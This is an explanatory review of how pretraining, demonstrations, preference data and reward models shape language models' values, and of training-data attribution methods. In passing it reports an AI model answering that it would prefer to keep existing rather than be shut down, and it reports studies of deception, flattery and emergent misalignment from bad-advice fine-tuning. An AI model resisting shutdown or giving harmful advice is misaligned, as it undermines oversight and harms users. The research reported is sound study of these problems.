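This is an argument about mechanism, and the direct evidence is thin. None of these experiments deleted one side of a political or moral question and then measured the model's position on it. *Alignment Pretraining* shows that deletion can shift a tendency, but its filtered model still chose the bad action on 31% of the questions, even after the researchers removed most of the text they could find on the subject.

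### Filtering demonstrations

Post-training datasets are much smaller, so finding the harmful examples in them should be easier. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system that predicts from a dataset whether training on it will make a model more deceptive, more prone to flattery or worse in some other way. Given one case where the problem appeared and one where it didn't, the system ranked the first as more likely to have the problem about 80% of the time.

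The researchers then used its predictions to remove examples from 1,000 conversations in UltraChat, a real post-training dataset. They trained four models on the result and tested them with multiple-choice questions. This filtering added the least bad behaviour in three of the models and tied with filtering by an ordinary classifier in the fourth. The results were mixed when they compared it with deleting the same number of conversations at random.

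An audit of GPT-4.1 in open-ended conversations was also inconclusive. The model's score for bad behaviour rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training on all the data, with overlapping error bars. A person could read 1,000 conversations in a few days, but it still isn't clear that anyone knows which ones to remove.

### Deletion, labelling and counterweighting

Developers who want to weaken a judgment's influence on a model can delete the found documents that express it, label them, or add documents that counter it.

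| Method | Where it worked | Where it did less well |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Technical subjects with their own vocabulary | Toxic text, where models became worse at recognising toxicity and sometimes harder to make safe |
| Labelling | Toxicity and personal information, with labels throughout pretraining | When the labels came only near the end or in post-training |
| Counterweighting | Behaviour in specific situations, with added documents about similar situations | When the added text was general fiction |

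Labelling and deletion both depend on finding the bad documents. If a filter deletes a sex educator's page by mistake, the model never learns from it, whereas a mislabelled page stays in the corpus. Labelling also works only if developers control the marker when people use the model. A company that runs its own chatbot can realistically do this, but anyone who downloads an open model can start the text with the "bad" marker. Deletion is therefore the better choice for dangerous knowledge in an open model.

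Counterweighting doesn't require anyone to find the bad documents, but it can take a lot of text. With 1,000 original documents, a developer would have to add 2,400 that name Canberra to bring Sydney's probability down to 0.21 without deleting anything. Tice and colleagues needed only about 1% of the corpus, perhaps because few existing documents describe an AI making these particular decisions. Far more documents express a common opinion about immigration or marriage, so counterweighting one might take more text.

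Deleting text may also become less useful as models grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared filtered web text with the unfiltered pool it came from. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on most of the filtered sets, however long it trained. For larger models the unfiltered pool eventually gave a lower loss, and the larger the model, the sooner this happened. This weakens the case for quality filters, but it doesn't show that unfiltered text is safe, because loss measures only how well a model predicts text.

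A developer who adds documents also has to decide what they should say. This is easy when the question has a right answer, such as what the capital of Australia is. On free childcare, the developer would have to choose how many documents to add on each side, and would then be responsible for a balance that no writer of the original text had chosen.

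## How annotators' judgments combine with those of found text

A developer who wants a model to answer "Canberra" can also leave the corpus unchanged and rely on post-training. The model has already learned its probabilities from found text, and post-training raises or lowers them according to annotators' judgments.

### How a reward changes the odds

In the final step of post-training, developers weigh the reward model's scores against the penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for a model that balances the two perfectly:

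tuned probability = starting probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Here β sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The starting model has usually had some training on demonstrations, but suppose it still gives Sydney 0.7 and Canberra 0.3. With only two possible answers, Z cancels out:

odds after = odds before × e^(β × reward gap)

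A filter also multiplies the odds. If annotators prefer the Canberra answer in 700 of 1,000 comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of log(7/3). With β at 1, the annotators' 7-to-3 odds for Canberra cancel the authors' 7-to-3 odds for Sydney, so each city gets a probability of 0.5.

An answer to which the starting model gives a very low probability needs a much larger reward. The table shows the reward Canberra would need to reach a final probability of 0.9, again with β at 1.

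| Starting probability of Canberra | Reward gap needed | Share of comparisons Canberra must win |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 95.5% |
| 0.01 | 6.8 | 99.89% |
| 0.001 | 9.1 | 99.99% |

Developers usually set β much higher than 1. At β = 10, the gap in the last row shrinks to 0.91, and Canberra would have to win only 71% of the comparisons. But the formula describes the best possible result, and training may fall short of it. The model learns from answers it generates itself, so an answer with a probability of 0.001 turns up about once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward model rarely scores it.

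If both answers get the same reward, the odds don't change, whatever the value of β.

### People and models who annotate

The best-known early account of annotators is *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which describes the people who labelled data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. It gave them written instructions to consider whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data. They agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons between answers.

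Because of such instructions, an annotation may reflect little of the annotator's own opinions. A contractor who opposes the death penalty may still prefer a well-organised answer in favour of it, because her task was to pick the more helpful answer. Her choice then reflects OpenAI's rules and her idea of helpfulness, and hardly her view of the death penalty.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to American opinion-poll questions with those of different groups of Americans. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback came closer than base models to the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. Most of the InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey had degrees, which may be part of the explanation. But annotators were not the only difference between the models, which are now several generations old.

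Models also do some of the annotators' work. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on a family of open models, a larger model wrote most of the answers in the demonstrations. Those answers depend on the larger model's own training, just as the ratings of web pages used in a filter depend on the training of the model that scores them.

### What preferred and rejected answers have in common

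*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) audited HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic in which annotators compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Five researchers sorted 6,501 examples into seven values drawn from philosophy and ethics journals. They labelled 37% as seeking information and 31% as wisdom or knowledge, but only 3% as justice or human and animal rights.

They then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on the whole dataset. It found almost the same mixture of values in preferred and rejected answers. Wisdom or knowledge made up 33.84% of the preferred examples and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice or rights made up 1.76% of each.

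The audit is better evidence of what people asked about than of what annotators valued. Many of the labels describe the user's request, such as a question about where to get a flu vaccination, and the preferred and rejected versions share that request. The classifier also processed at most 128 tokens of each example, so in longer conversations it may have missed the answer that differed.

Some preferred answers were bad. When a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, the preferred answer suggested changing the definition of a woman. Annotators can choose only between the answers they are given, so whoever preferred this one may not have approved of it.

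### Reward models built on different language models

Annotators compare a limited number of answers, but a reward model has to score any answer to any question. Developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model, so what the language model learned earlier may affect the scores that the annotators' choices don't determine.

Christian and colleagues looked for this in ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. They asked 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half of the versions asked for the worst thing instead. For each reward model, they ranked words from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled to measure two kinds of concern:

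- agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability"
- communion, meaning relationships with others, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship"

The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers to the positive questions than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The Gemma group's ten highest-scoring words included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. The Llama group's included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

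The negative questions help check whether a model simply gives high scores to familiar words, since such a model would also rank "love" highly as the worst thing in the world. For agency and communion, the difference between the two groups reversed on these questions, as it should if the scores reflect something like a value. The results were less clear with a second dictionary, on moral concerns. Words for authority, loyalty and sanctity showed the same difference for the best thing as for the worst, which is hard to interpret as a difference in values.

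The researchers then compared the probabilities that the underlying language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to 82 nouns from the dictionary. They found the same pattern in both the post-trained and the base versions.

They also turned the tuning formula around. Any two language models define a reward that would convert one into the other, and it depends on the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. To stop very rare words from dominating, they weighted this by the average probability:

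score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for a word and q is Llama's. If p were 0.1 and q were 0.5, the score would be 0.48. Of the more than 85,000 scores for the "greatest thing ever" question, "Freedom" had the highest, at 0.50, and "Love" had the second-lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of post-trained Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

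The ten reward models differed in their training data and methods as well as in their language models, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and used identical settings and preference data. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then stayed roughly the same. During training, the Gemma-based model's score for "choice" rose, as did the Llama-based model's scores for "marriages" and "families".

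They repeated this with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount did.

| Comparison | Preference pairs | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Still present |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Much narrower |
| Qwen and either of the others | Up to 106,000 | Did not close |
| Llama and Gemma, other developers' reward models | More than 630,000 | Still large |

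The last row is not a fair test of quantity because those developers used a method that deliberately preserves the language model's ability to generate text, and it may preserve the model's preferences too. The researchers tested only one size of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, and its gap with the others seemed to widen during training on Skywork.

The training runs are also narrow in what they measure, which is how single words rank in reply to one question. Reward models learn from full answers, and the single words they score highest can be strange. The Qwen-based model's highest-scoring words included "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of the "merchantability" found in software licences. Christian and colleagues point out that earlier work found similar patterns with longer answers, but it is still unclear how much the gap matters in an ordinary conversation.

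### Whether pretraining is the source

Google and Meta had already post-trained the models that these runs started from, so the gap could have come from those companies' annotators. The base versions show the same pattern, which is evidence against this. But Christian and colleagues compared only one pair of base models in this way, and post-training may have added to an existing difference.

Pretraining doesn't always mean predicting an author's next word, either. *Gemma 2* says that the 2B and 9B models learned to match the probabilities of a larger model, called the teacher:

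loss = −Σ p(teacher) × log p(student)

The sum covers every token on the list. If the teacher gives Sydney a probability of 0.8, the best-fitting student does too, even if only 70% of the documents have Sydney in that position. The found text still supplies the context, but the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities. Llama 3.2 3B also learned partly from larger Llama models, according to NVIDIA's *Model Information* page. So both models in the main comparison learned some of their judgments from other models.

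This can't be the whole explanation for the difference. Google trained the 27B Gemma model without a teacher, and three of the four Gemma-based reward models use it. When Christian and colleagues compared the post-trained version of the 27B model with Llama 3.2 3B, "Love" and "Freedom" were again at opposite ends. The larger models that taught the smaller ones presumably learned from found text too, so the smaller models would have learned from its writers indirectly.

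Those authors are hard to find, mainly because neither company has disclosed its corpus. *Gemma 2* mentions "web documents, code, and science articles", and the Llama page mentions publicly available sources. The families also differ in their filters, token lists and architecture. Gemma's preference for communion might come from what people wrote, or from a filter that removed abusive text and left more affectionate text behind. To separate these explanations, somebody would have to train the same architecture on two known corpora, as the developers of Talkie did with old and modern text, and then build a reward model on each of the resulting models.

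### Demonstrations and stances

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models through post-training to see when their stances changed. They used four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At regular intervals, the models answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. In a check of 100 answers, the researchers agreed with its classification 92% of the time.

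Stances changed early in training on demonstrations, and the direction depended on the dataset. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, made Llama 3 3B more neutral on immigration. It raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 0.15. These results match the datasets, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

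The demonstrations reflected models' judgments more than people's. Real users wrote the prompts in WildChat, but ChatGPT wrote the answers. An OpenAI model wrote most of Alpaca, starting from 175 examples written by people. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of WildChat's neutral conversations and found that 62% were refusals and 38% gave a balanced account. The neutrality that the new models learned was therefore often ChatGPT's habit of declining to answer.

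The researchers next trained these models on preference data from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They compared three algorithms. PPO uses a reward model and a penalty, as described above. DPO trains the language model directly on preference pairs, and SimPO is a simpler variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting version.

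Bhatia and colleagues conclude that standard preference data causes "minimal to no value drift", but "usually smaller" would be fairer than "minimal". "Minimal" seems right for abortion, where support rose by 0.05 to 0.11 in the UltraFeedback runs. But support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, more than the 0.15 that Alpaca added to support for immigration.

They attribute the small changes to the data, in which preferred and rejected answers usually take a similar stance and differ mainly in style. To test this, they had a language model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and always labelled the same side as preferred. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance rose in the Llama 3 3B model trained on WildChat.

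| Preferred stance | PPO | SimPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| For immigration | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Against immigration | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| For abortion | −0.01 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Against abortion | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The same preferences had almost no effect with PPO and a very large effect with another algorithm. PPO doesn't always have so little effect, since it raised opposition to climate action by 0.42 in another of the models. How much annotators' judgments count therefore depends partly on the algorithm, which developers may choose for other reasons, such as cost.

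Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, also found that preference data can steer models when the pairs differ clearly in a value. They searched six public datasets for such pairs on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. They couldn't find enough pairs for 17 of the values, but they needed 4,000 per value and used no pair twice, so some of these values may be less rare than that suggests.

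Studies of much larger models also suggest that demonstrations matter. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, researchers further trained the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only on demonstrations ("SFT"). On most safety tests, these models scored much like the finished products. The researchers call this result informal and don't extend it to other model families. The result also doesn't separate the effect of demonstrations from that of pretraining. A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that removing demonstrations with an undesirable trait often works surprisingly poorly, so examples that don't visibly show a trait may also teach it.

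### Political text in post-training data

OLMo 3 is one of the few models whose demonstrations and preference data researchers can inspect. Ceron and colleagues ran a classifier on pretraining corpora and found more left-leaning than right-leaning text. They also ran it on both OLMo 3 datasets.

| Dataset | Documents labelled | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
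| Preference data | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

On average, 2.46% of post-training documents leaned left or right, compared with 5.4% of pretraining documents, but the political text in post-training data was more one-sided. Its stance was significantly stronger than in pretraining on five of the eight policy issues for demonstrations, and on three for preference data. Classifier errors matter more in post-training data because so few documents count as right-leaning. For preference data, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents matters less than any difference between preferred and rejected answers, since the loss depends only on that difference.

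OLMo 3's base model already leaned in the same direction as the finished one. The correlation between the model's stances and its data was 0.92 for the main pretraining corpus and 0.96 for demonstrations, with confidence intervals that overlap almost completely. Because both stages favored the same stances, the correlations can't show how much each contributed. To find out, researchers would have to retrain OLMo 3 with balanced demonstrations and measure how far its stances moved.

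### How the results fit together

Demonstrations change the starting probability in the tuning formula, and preference data changes the reward. Pretraining affects both, because developers also build the reward model from a language model.

A small set of demonstrations can have a large effect because the model has already learned to express opposing opinions in pretraining. It can argue for or against immigration, for example, and each is likely in some contexts. Demonstrations all come from one context, an assistant answering a user, and thousands of consistent answers can determine how the model responds there. This fits the idea that post-training selects one character from the many that a model learned to simulate. It also means that the 6.28 to 1 imbalance could matter even though political demonstrations are rare.

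Preference data has less effect on stances when both answers take the same side. Annotators then reward the clearer or more polite answer, and the reward model learns little about which stance on immigration to prefer. It still scores answers for and against, and any difference between those scores may be inherited from the language model it started as. With β at 10, an inherited reward gap of only 0.2 multiplies the odds of the favored stance by about 7.

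Bhatia and colleagues found that demonstrations set most stances, while Christian and colleagues found that differences from pretraining persist. Both findings can be true because demonstrations can change two models' stances without removing the difference between them. For example, the same demonstrations could make Llama and Qwen both more neutral on immigration but still leave one more favourable than the other. Christian and colleagues compared Gemma and Llama after their companies' full post-training, and the two still differed over love and freedom in the same direction as their base versions.

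## Tracing a model's behaviour to particular documents

Gemma's preference for love and Llama's for freedom probably come from pretraining, but nobody outside Google and Meta can search the corpora they used for the texts responsible. Even with an open corpus, researchers still have to work out which documents mattered, a problem called data attribution. They usually define a document's contribution counterfactually, as how differently the model would behave if its developers had left that document out.

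A document can agree with a model's answer without having contributed to it. Other documents can contribute without stating the answer, for example by making the model more likely to produce the word "Sydney" in any sentence about Australia.

### Removing one document or all 700

In the running example, 700 of 1,000 documents name Sydney and 300 name Canberra, so the best-fitting probability for Sydney is 0.7000. Removing one Sydney document lowers it to 699/999, or about 0.6997, while removing all 700 lowers it to zero. The model would therefore be almost the same without any one author's document, even though the 700 together account for the whole error.

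The counterfactual helps even less if the system always gives its most likely answer. A developer could remove any 399 of the Sydney documents and users would still see "Sydney" every time. Removing the 400th would produce a tie, and removing the 401st would change the answer to Canberra. But which document comes 401st depends only on the order of removal, so the counterfactual doesn't identify a responsible author. Counting documents also can't answer the moral question of whether the authors still share some responsibility.

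Attributing a model's behaviour to a particular document makes more sense when few others contain the same information. If only one page in the corpus gives a minor poet's birthday, a model trained without it could fail to give the correct date except by chance. But if two websites carry that page, removing either copy may change very little, even though the two copies are the model's only source for the date.

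### Why researchers rarely retrain

The direct way to measure a document's contribution to a model's behaviour is to train the model again without that document. Doing this for every document in a corpus of several hundred million would take several hundred million training runs.

Training is also partly random. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that two runs on the same data can produce different outputs, because of the order of the documents or the random numbers the model starts from. This variation would easily hide a shift from 0.7000 to 0.6997. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of 50 examples from a set of just 1,024, using a small version of GPT-2. Everything was repeated 50 times to average out the randomness, which took 2,550 training runs.

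*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes a similar experiment with a small network and a dataset about concrete. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing a single example was close to zero until the researchers averaged over very many runs. The effects were real but too small to see in one comparison. Removing a group of examples gives a more stable measurement, according to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), so many tests of attribution methods remove groups.

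### Estimating a removal without retraining

Influence functions estimate the effect of a removal from the finished model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The reasoning goes like this:

1. At the end of training, the average loss is at its minimum, so the pushes that all the documents exert on the parameters cancel out. A document's push depends on the gradient of its loss, which measures how its loss changes with each parameter.
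2. Removing one of N documents leaves a small imbalance, equal to 1/N of that document's gradient.
3. The parameters move until the remaining documents balance again. How far they move depends on the curvature, which measures how quickly those documents push back. Where the curvature is high, the parameters hardly move, so the formula uses its inverse.
4. The gradient of the behaviour then converts this movement into a change in whatever the researcher is measuring, such as the probability of "Sydney".

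Put together:

change in behaviour ≈ (1/N) × gradient of behaviour × inverse curvature × gradient of document's loss

In the example, the model needs only one parameter, the gap between Sydney's score and Canberra's. The gradient of Sydney's probability is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the curvature is also 0.21. The gradient of a Sydney document's loss is −0.3. The estimate is therefore (1/1,000) × 0.21 × (1/0.21) × (−0.3) = −0.0003, which matches the true change from 0.7000 to 0.6997.

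The curvature is a table with a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, it would have a billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse and colleagues used a method called EK-FAC, which treats the model's layers as independent of each other. The formula also assumes that training reached a single best solution, but developers stop training earlier, and many different settings of the parameters may fit equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore checked their estimates against the effect of changing a document's weight while keeping the model close to its trained state, instead of against full retraining.

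Adding up the estimates for single documents causes another problem:

| Sydney documents removed | True probability of "Sydney" | Probability from adding up single estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6997 | 0.6997 |
| 70 | 0.677 | 0.679 |
| 350 | 0.538 | 0.595 |
| 700 | 0 | 0.49 |

The sum of the individual effects is accurate for small groups but misses most of the effect of removing all 700 documents. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that the effects add up only in the approximation, not in real removals. Each removal makes the remaining Sydney documents matter more, which the formula leaves out.

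### Comparing internal states and matching words

Other methods compare the model's internal states, the numbers it computes as it reads a text. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the state at the end of a prompt and the gradient of the state at the start of the answer. It computes both for a bad answer and for each training example, then ranks the examples by their similarity to the bad answer.

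Researchers tested the method, RepT, by planting harmful examples in a fine-tuning dataset. Of the 100 examples that RepT ranked highest, between 98 and 100 were planted, depending on the model. The best of six older methods found between 43 and 56. Models trained without the planted examples rarely gave the harmful answers, so the examples as a group caused that behaviour. But they also differed sharply from the ordinary instructions around them, which may have made them easier to find than one forum post about Australia among many similar ones.

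The third approach searches the corpus for the words in the model's output, without examining the model's internals. The best-known example, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), searches trillions of training tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the steps. The system splits the output into tokens and, starting from each new word, looks up the longest passage that appears verbatim in the corpus. It uses a sorted index, so it doesn't have to read the whole corpus. It then drops any match that lies inside a longer one. For a short biography of Celine Dion, the matches include "performing at a young age and gained".

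This method can show that a phrase was in the training data, which the other two cannot do by themselves, but not that the phrase influenced the model. For the Sydney error, it could return the novel and the satirical guide along with the sincere forum posts, and it would miss posts that made the same claim in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes the same weakness in computer code. When variables were renamed, OLMoTrace still did well on passages of 7 tokens but did much worse than a competing method on passages longer than 15.

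### Facts, reasoning and values in the early studies

Grosse and colleagues found that no handful of documents explained a typical answer. An influence of 1 means that adding another copy of a training sequence would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. None of the eight answers they plotted had a sequence above 1, and values above 0.1 were rare. Still, for the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of sequences supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence.

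One example comes close to a question about values. A user asked an AI assistant whether it consented to being shut down, and it answered that it would prefer to continue existing. For an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential training sequences shared words with this answer but hardly any meaning, and one was about Anglican bishops in America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. Another described a man close to death in a desert.

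Grosse and colleagues conclude that such answers come more from imitation than from planning, which fits the results of *Alignment Pretraining*. But they searched only part of the corpus, and the models they analysed were smaller than the assistant that gave the answer. They also didn't retrain a model without the science-fiction scene.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared which documents influenced the answers of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters to factual questions and to mathematical reasoning questions. Ranking a whole corpus for a single question would have taken about as much compute as pretraining, so they ranked a sample of 5 million documents. The answers to factual questions appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger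 one, while the answers to reasoning questions almost never did. A document that influenced one problem about the slope of a line tended to influence the others too, and the top documents often contained code or formulas for the method. The models seemed to draw on particular documents for facts, and on a broader set of worked procedures for reasoning.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched all 365 million passages used to train an 8-billion-parameter model. They compared their gradient method, TrackStar, with BM25, a standard formula for matching words.

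| Measure | BM25 | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Average rise in the fact's probability after one more training step on a top-ten passage | 0.83 points | 2.11 points |

Word matching was better at finding passages that stated a fact, and gradients were better at finding passages that changed the model. But that change was measured on a finished model, so it is imperfect evidence of what the model learned from during training. A passage that taught it a fact early in training might have little effect now.

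Some of the influential passages suggest that the model was guessing. When it correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor in California with the same first name. Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 wrong answers. TrackStar found a supporting passage for 28.5% of them, but many of those answers were acceptable alternatives, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais when the answer key listed "comedian". Most of the errors looked like guesses from partial information, which fits the earlier finding that many false claims don't come from an author's mistake.

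Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. They point to the problems with curvature and unfinished training, and also argue that a change in a model's parameters doesn't reliably correspond to a change in its behaviour.

### Whether the methods agree and find the right documents

Two methods that both seem useful can trace the same behaviour to different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, internal states, separate text-comparison models or shared words. Methods of the same type agreed to some extent, but methods of different types agreed little. Rankings from gradients and from text-comparison models were almost uncorrelated.

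A second test used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same type. The choice of method can therefore determine the result, and the study doesn't show which method is right. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about a document's influence.

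To find out which methods are right, researchers need cases where they already know the source. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) created such cases for their Controlled Attribution Benchmark in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so the model could have learned the answers only from their documents. They varied the number of training documents for each fact.

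With one document per fact, a well-known gradient method called TRAK found the right one about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. EK-FAC's score fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the test questions reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout, but the invented names made word matching unusually easy. These results suggest that tracing would be hard in the Sydney example, where hundreds of documents repeat the claim and many others mention the city for different reasons.

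Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to how the methods score a document. Only a few of its words may teach the fact, but the usual score combines every token. The ordinary loss also hides words the model has already learned, because its gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident:

gradient of ordinary loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

If the model gives a word a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the ordinary loss is only a hundredth of the gradient of the log-odds. When the researchers switched to the log-odds and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens, the share of correct documents rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

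Switching to the log-odds also helped in a retraining test. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered a model's accuracy on the facts by 8% when TRAK used the original loss, and by 40% when it used the log-odds. These are large improvements, but the benchmark covers fine-tuning and one-token answers, not a view that a model expresses over several paragraphs.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to pretraining. The researchers trained small models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. If only the models trained with those sentences learned the pattern or fact, the sentences must have taught it, and an attribution method should rank them highly. On average, the methods found relevant sentences, but these didn't always contain the pattern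 or fact itself.

### A test on bad advice

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrowly bad advice can make it give harmful answers about unrelated subjects. The researchers fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. A judge model then rated about 45% of the fine-tuned model's answers to test questions as misaligned.

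To measure influence, they collected ten answers to each of 44 questions and computed the gradient that separated the misaligned answers from the others. They then tried different ways of removing a fifth of the training examples, retraining the model 12 times for each method.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | About 45% |
| The most influential fifth | About 40% |
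| The least influential fifth | Almost 55% |
| The least harmful fifth, according to a safety classifier | About 47% |

Removing the fifth of the examples that the classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference. The influence scores therefore contained information about the behaviour that a reader looking for the worst advice might miss. But even the best selection left most of the misalignment in place, and models trained only on the least influential examples still became misaligned.

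The most influential examples also differed between models. Scores from one model helped somewhat in filtering another's data, but they worked best on the model that produced them. The influence of a piece of bad advice therefore depends on the model and can't be measured once for all of them. The data were also only a few thousand demonstrations on one subject, which is a far easier case than a web corpus.

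### Judging attribution by training decisions

In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge attribution by whether it leads to better pretraining decisions. A ranking of documents applies only to the run that produced it. But if researchers can explain why certain documents ranked highly, for example by their structure, they can turn that explanation into a filter and test it on new text. Matlin and colleagues want such filters to compete with ordinary quality classifiers using the same total resources, including those spent on attribution. They say their position fails if the filters don't outperform the classifiers.

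Matlin and colleagues report no experiments of their own, but the test they propose is useful for developers, who can otherwise use a lot of computation on rankings that change nothing. It wouldn't show an author whether her writing shaped an existing model. As they point out, text that helped to form an ability may be of little use in later training, so usefulness and past contribution need separate evidence.

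Attribution is starting to take less computation, at least for fine-tuning. With Nautiyal's *Traceprop* (2026), recording the necessary gradients added 2.6% to the training time of a billion-parameter model. But gradient attribution did no better than simpler methods at finding planted or mislabelled examples.

### Claims about documents, sources and attitudes

Attribution can currently support the claim that a model's exact words appear in a particular document. It can sometimes support the stronger claim that the model learned a rare fact from that document, if the document is the only source and retraining without it removes the fact. It can't show that a particular forum post taught a model to say "Sydney". *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) warns against treating influence estimates as definitive evidence about individual examples, especially in sensitive cases.

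Claims about groups of sources are easier to test, because researchers can remove or replace the whole group. *Rewriting History* (2025) replaced documents relevant to certain questions during pretraining, and accuracy on those questions fell. Adding relevant documents raised it. The Llama experiment with Chinese state media also tested a group of sources, but it measured how favourable the answers were rather than whether they were correct.

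In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) traced how a real campaign by volunteers to add animal welfare material to Wikipedia influenced a language model. They fine-tuned a billion-parameter model on 118 of the volunteers' passages and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages. In all five training runs, the ten most influential documents for questions about animal welfare came from the campaign, compared with four to six of the ten for other questions about the same companies and people. The rankings of individual passages were less stable. For example, a passage about a restaurant group's promise on battery-cage eggs reached the top ten in four of the five runs.

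Brazilek and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that such a campaign measurably shapes how models handle its subject. Half of their training documents came from the campaign, whereas in a real corpus the share would be tiny. Other text about animal welfare might have ranked just as highly. They also measured how well the model predicted text, not what it said to users. One of the three researchers belongs to the group that made the edits.

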